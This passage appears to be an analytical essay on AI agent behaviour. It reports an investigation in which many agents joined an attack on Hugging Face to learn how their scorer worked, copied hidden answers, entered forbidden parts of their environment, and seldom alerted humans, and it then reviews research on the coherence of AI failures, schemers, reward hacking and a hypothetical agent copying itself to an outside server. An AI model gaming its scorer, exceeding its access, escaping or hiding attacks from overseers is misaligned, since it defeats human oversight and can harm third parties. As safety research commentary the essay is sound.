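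The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for information about the scorer. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, and only 21 in helping their peers. An AI model made these classifications, and the investigators didn't have time to check them closely.

Selection for high scores predicts this behavior better than the other two comparisons do, and there is direct evidence of the mechanism. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some agents for copying hidden answers and for breaking into parts of their environment they weren't supposed to use. Both behaviors became more common during training. We would also expect fitness-seekers to be interested in the scorer.

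### Costly help, silence and refusals

The agents helped each other more than selection for individual scores would predict. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. Coordinating agents recruited volunteers for this, often ones that had nearly used up their computing budgets, and sometimes pressed reluctant volunteers to keep their promises. One agent agreed to end its run early even though it had a very large budget left. METR did not notice any agents free-riding by steering others toward shared work while concentrating on their own tasks.

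The agents that volunteered to help often gave up less than it seems. Many had already seen the answer to their task and believed that the grader would reject them anyway. The agent that first proposed one type of risky experiment called off its own attempt when it judged the risk to its score too high.

Even so, training normally weakens behavior that lowers an agent's own reward. Self-sacrifice could survive if developers sometimes scored agents as a team, much as Muir selected hens by the results of the whole cage. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had received some training in collaboration, but that training was outside the scope of the investigation. Unless we know how it worked, selection could explain either selfishness or sacrifice, so the sacrifices are not evidence for an explanation based on selection.

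Predictions based on the bystander experiments were also wrong here. With more than a thousand other agents around, each agent had a good excuse to leave the risky experiments to someone else, but many volunteered. Recruiters often addressed a particular agent, which makes it harder for that agent to assume that someone else will act. But other agents started experimenting as soon as they read about the idea.

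The human comparison better predicts how the agents responded to the attack itself. Many recognized that it was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. Yet of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90 percent soon joined. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human. One of them decided that reporting exposed passwords wasn't its job, and none of the others alerted anyone either.

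People in large groups make similar excuses, but we would also expect silence from selection, since reporting the attack would not have raised an agent's score. Some agents also saw no way to reach a human. METR had no comparable agents that came across such an attack alone, so we can't tell whether the agents stayed silent because others were present.

One agent judged the attack malicious and refused to take part. Another considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the board for permission. A third vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the second agent obeyed. The third agent used the same name as the one that had found the passwords for the attack. Like the character-trained models that made excuses for harmful answers, it seems to have kept some principles while breaking others. Selection for high scores doesn't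 predict the veto, because the email might have helped the agents score higher.

Nobody designed the group's organization. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active. Others introduced personal mailboxes, rules for vetoing plans, and signatures to prevent impersonation. An agent with little budget left passed its notes to one with far more so that its knowledge could outlast it, as people's knowledge does in human culture. METR believes that the group achieved things that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone.

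The comparison with complex systems predicts this kind of surprise, but not what the group would try to do. Steinhardt expected complex systems to develop goals such as growth, and 66 of the 100 agents showed interest in gaining shared infrastructure or passwords. But more access was also useful for fooling the scorer, which many of the agents had wanted to do before they found the board.

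## Whether more intelligent systems pursue goals more consistently

An ideal optimizer never works against itself, so forecasters who use one as their model for future AI usually expect systems to become more coherent as they become more intelligent. Coherence is the degree to which a system's actions serve one consistent set of goals. There is good reason to expect coherence to increase, because inconsistency can leave an agent worse off. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea might pay a little for each swap and end up with the original drink and less money. A more intelligent agent should notice the loss and stop swapping.

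The behavior of people and organizations suggests that more intelligent systems do not pursue goals more consistently. Besides making errors of reasoning, people start diets and abandon them, and governments have subsidized tobacco farming while paying for campaigns against smoking. If AI systems turn out to be similar, their failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

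### The 2023 survey

In *The Hot Mess Theory of AI Misalignment* (2023), machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent. To test this, he recruited 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had worked in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them wrote lists of well-known machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five people, including one of the list writers, then ranked all 60 entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He didn't tell the participants his hypothesis.

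In Sohl-Dickstein's survey, entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence in all three groups. The correlation looked strong for living creatures (including people) and machine learning models, and moderate for organizations. Models also ranked as far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggests this may be because evolution preserves greater intelligence only when it improves an animal's fitness. He concluded that a superhuman AI probably won't single-mindedly pursue a wrong goal, but he described the survey as a pilot.

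It isn't clear what the raters were judging when they ranked coherence. They differed widely in those rankings, though they largely agreed about intelligence. Their instructions combined several questions, including whether an entity seems to optimize one fixed goal and whether it undermines itself. Simple things do well on the question about a fixed goal because their behavior is easy to describe. For example, if an oak tree and a rat both need water and each is in a box with a lever that releases it, the rat may learn to use the lever but the oak never will. The oak may still seem more coherent, even though the rat is better at getting water. Sohl-Dickstein raised a similar doubt himself, noting that crows may seem less coherent than sea anemones only because people understand fewer of a crow's actions.

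The choice of entries could also have created part of the correlation. Suppose that intelligence and coherence are unrelated, that half of all organizations are high in each, and that an organization becomes well known unless it is low in both. Among the well-known organizations, all the unintelligent ones are coherent, but only half of the intelligent ones are. The correlation in this group is then −0.5, although it is zero among all organizations. The lists of people and of machine learning models could have the same flaw, since they also consisted of well-known examples. The list of organisms is less vulnerable, because an organism can be well known even if it is neither intelligent nor coherent, as the sea anemone is.

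Even if more intelligent systems do tend to be less coherent, that may not make a powerful AI much safer. An amoeba is arguably more coherent than a person, but people kill amoebas when they pour bleach down a drain. The raters put the US Congress near the bottom for coherence, yet it makes laws for the whole country. Sohl-Dickstein accepts that greater ability could outweigh lower coherence, and suggests that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its ability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. By that measure, an agent with 1,000 units of ability that applies 10 percent of it coherently would be about 11 times as effective as one with 10 units that applies 90 percent.

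### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. The group, which includes Sohl-Dickstein, gave models the same task many times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. Incoherence is the variance divided by the error, so it runs from 0 (the model always makes the same mistake) to 1 (its mistakes follow no pattern). The table shows examples in which the right answer is 0.

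| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 or −3, equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 or 5, equally often | 9 | 4 | 13 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 or −0.1, equally often | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

The model in the last row is almost exactly right, yet it has the highest possible incoherence, because the measure depends on what kind of errors a model makes, not on how many or how large they are.

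On coding tasks, Hägele and colleagues checked which automated tests each attempt passed. If a model's code passes a test in a fraction *p* of attempts, the bias² is (1 − *p*)², the variance is *p*(1 − *p*) and the error is 1 − *p*, so the incoherence for that test is *p*. A model whose code passes a test in 27 of 30 attempts has an incoherence of 0.9 on that test, compared with 0.1 for a model whose code passes in 3 of 30.

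Across many tests, incoherence also depends on how the failures are distributed. A model that always passes half of the tests and always fails the other half has an incoherence of 0. A model that passes each test half of the time has the same overall score but an incoherence of 0.5.

### What the study found

The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all from 2025. They answered multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, fixed real software problems, and responded to questions about safety, such as how they felt about being disconnected. The researchers usually collected at least 30 attempts per question.

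The clearest result was that errors became more incoherent, meaning more varied, as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Everyone makes more mistakes on harder tasks, but those mistakes don't have to be more varied. A hard question with a tempting wrong answer can lead a model to the same mistake every time, so the result was not as obvious as one reader of the study thought.

To reduce the influence of difficulty, Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer than median reasoning were about as accurate as the others, but their errors were considerably more incoherent. This doesn't show that long reasoning causes the incoherence. A question may have plausible short arguments for only one or two answers but plausible long arguments for any of them, and this would be a property of the question rather than of the model.

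Unlike reasoning that happened to run long, telling models to reason for longer slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because the models had more chances to correct themselves. Averaging several answers helped more. With o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, as expected from statistical theory. Averaging works for exam questions but often not for actions, since an agent can't undo and repeat some actions, such as deleting a database.

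Larger models' errors were not consistently more or less coherent than those of smaller models. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. Their errors were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were about as coherent or less so, though this trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, while Meta's Llama 3 models were an exception on the general knowledge questions.

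Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a simple program that moved toward the lowest point of a mathematical function in steps of fixed length. The networks, which had between 47,000 and 5 million weights, learned to predict each next step from 20,000 of the optimizer's runs. They then took 2,048 steps on their own. Bias fell much faster than variance as the networks got larger. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

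### The dispute over the conclusions

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique by the blogger RobertM, objects that small networks missed the lowest point because they couldn't follow the path, not because they were aiming somewhere else. The experiment therefore shows how skill changes with network size, which may be of little use for understanding an AI that is skilled but has the wrong goal. The objection is fair, because every training example led to the lowest point and the networks had little opportunity to learn a wrong goal.

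The critique also argues that low bias and higher variance do not guarantee safety. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an incoherence of almost 1, but it could be extremely capable. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would still be a much better position, because any unintended goals would differ between copies of the model and change over time.

RobertM also thinks the study assumes there are no schemers, while Sohl-Dickstein says a schemer's failures would count as bias because it consistently brings about an outcome that people don't want. Sohl-Dickstein is right if the test includes the situations in which a schemer would act. If the schemer behaves well throughout the test, researchers will measure only its unintended mistakes, which may be entirely random.

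According to the critique, coherence stayed the same or increased with model size in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein replied that incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of three settings. But those two, the 2023 survey and the small networks, are the least informative about current language models.

Another argument in the study is that very few possible dynamical systems (systems that change over time according to rules) are optimizers, so we shouldn't expect AI to become one without considerable effort. Critics replied that very few such systems produce grammatical English either, yet developers have built some that do. Sohl-Dickstein agreed that both take work. He pointed out that companies try to reduce their models' total error, rather than bias or variance specifically, so we can't infer from their efforts which kind of error will remain.

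One commenter gave a better reason to take the results seriously. Soares's argument about capabilities outrunning training depends on an AI's skills working in new situations where its intended goals fail. A skilled system with a wrong goal should usually make the same choice each time, so its failures should be mostly bias. Finding mostly variance in new situations would be some evidence against Soares's premise. The commenter considered the evidence extremely weak, which seems right because the study mostly used ordinary test questions rather than situations designed to separate skills from goals.

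The researchers accepted part of the criticism. A co-author wrote that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and the paper now uses "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein apologized for a hastily written blog post about the study. Hägele and colleagues revised the post but still count the results as some evidence that future failures may resemble industrial accidents.

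Hägele and colleagues make an exception for flawed training scores. In the worked example, suppose training rewards the answer 3 although the right answer is 0. A poor learner will give scattered answers, while a perfect learner will say 3 every time, with an error of 9 and an incoherence of 0. Greater ability would then make the failure more coherent. They believe their own tasks had no serious flaw of this kind, and they recommend more research on reward hacking for this reason. Since reward hacking is common in real training, this exception could cover many of the cases that matter.

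### Three meanings of coherence

Much of the dispute comes from using one word for several qualities that can vary separately.

| Meaning | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Repeatable answers | An agent fixes a bug on Monday but can't fix the same bug on Tuesday |
| Efficient internal trade-offs | Two departments of one company bid against each other for a building |
| Persistence toward a goal | An agent abandons a month-long project after a day |

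A chess program that picks its openings at random plays differently from game to game, but it always tries to win. Google probably made more efficient internal trade-offs when it had fewer than ten employees, but it can pursue far larger projects now.

The bias and variance study measures repeatability. Newer models don't seem to have improved much in this respect. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each agent tried every task five times, on one benchmark of general research tasks and another of customer service. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency is

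(2*p* − 1)².

An agent that succeeds in all five attempts at a task, or fails in all five, scores 1 for consistency. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Consistency remained low even for recent models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models know more ways to approach a task. Another possible reason is that weak models can score high by failing every time.

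Agents may also repeat themselves when they are wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs with four models. Agents were right 82 to 87 percent of the time on tasks where they used at most two different sequences of actions, and 41 to 65 percent of the time on tasks where they used four or more. But on the hardest questions, three of the four models did worse when they were more consistent. This complicates the idea that failures on hard tasks are mostly random, although repeating the same actions isn't the same as repeating the same answer.

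*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that models made misaligned by narrow training contradicted themselves when asked the same question again. Similarly, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only some of the time in the insecure-code experiment. Such a model seems to take on a bad character intermittently rather than to have adopted a settled plan.

The evidence on internal trade-offs better supports the ideal-optimizer picture. Researchers ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and look for cycles, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. Choosing at random between each pair of three options produces a cycle a quarter of the time. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that cycles became rarer as models got larger and fell below 1 percent in the largest. A utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the model values it, also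 predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models'.

Later studies partly confirm this. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), a comparison of 20 models, the more capable ones had fewer cycles in their choices between questions from the website Quora (r = −0.67). But some weak models tend to pick whichever option comes first, which produces cycles when the order changes. Without the models that did this most often, the correlation for Quora questions was −0.60. For a set of work tasks it was only −0.25, which chance could easily explain.

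A more demanding test is to improve one option and check whether the model values it more. A model that prefers preventing a small flood to planting a forest should also prefer preventing a large flood to planting that forest. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) reports how often three sizes of GPT-5.4 passed a strict test of this kind.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
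| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three models, so it seems to make preferences more consistent, but the largest model did worse than the middle one. Long reasoning is also associated with less repeatable errors. The two findings are compatible because consistent preferences and repeatable errors are different kinds of coherence.

Consistent preferences may also have little influence on what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to the choices of seven models on four subjects, such as countries and policies. The rankings predicted an average of 94.4 percent of further choices, but the paper reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behavior. A model can rank outcomes consistently when asked and still not work to bring about the ones it ranks highest.

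The danger that the ideal-optimizer picture describes depends most on how persistently a system pursues a goal, which none of these studies measures directly. Agents are clearly more persistent than they used to be, as their progress on long software tasks shows. They can also persist at something their developers didn't want, as the OpenAI agents did when they spent days trying to learn how their test was scored. Companies have a strong incentive to make agents more persistent, because customers will pay for agents that can finish long projects.

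An agent can be persistent within a run but unpredictable between runs. Suppose an agent does its job properly in 99 percent of runs, but in the other 1 percent it spends a week trying to copy itself to an outside server. If we classify each run only as safe or unsafe, the incoherence of its errors is 0.99. Yet 1,000 runs would include about ten determined attempts to escape. If those ten runs had different aims, they would probably interfere with each other, as Sohl-Dickstein expects. If they had the same aim and could share notes, they could continue each other's work.

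Researchers could test an agent's persistence by restarting it many times from the middle of a run that has begun to go wrong. If most of the restarted runs continue toward the same bad outcome, the agent is persistent, even if it rarely goes wrong in the first place.
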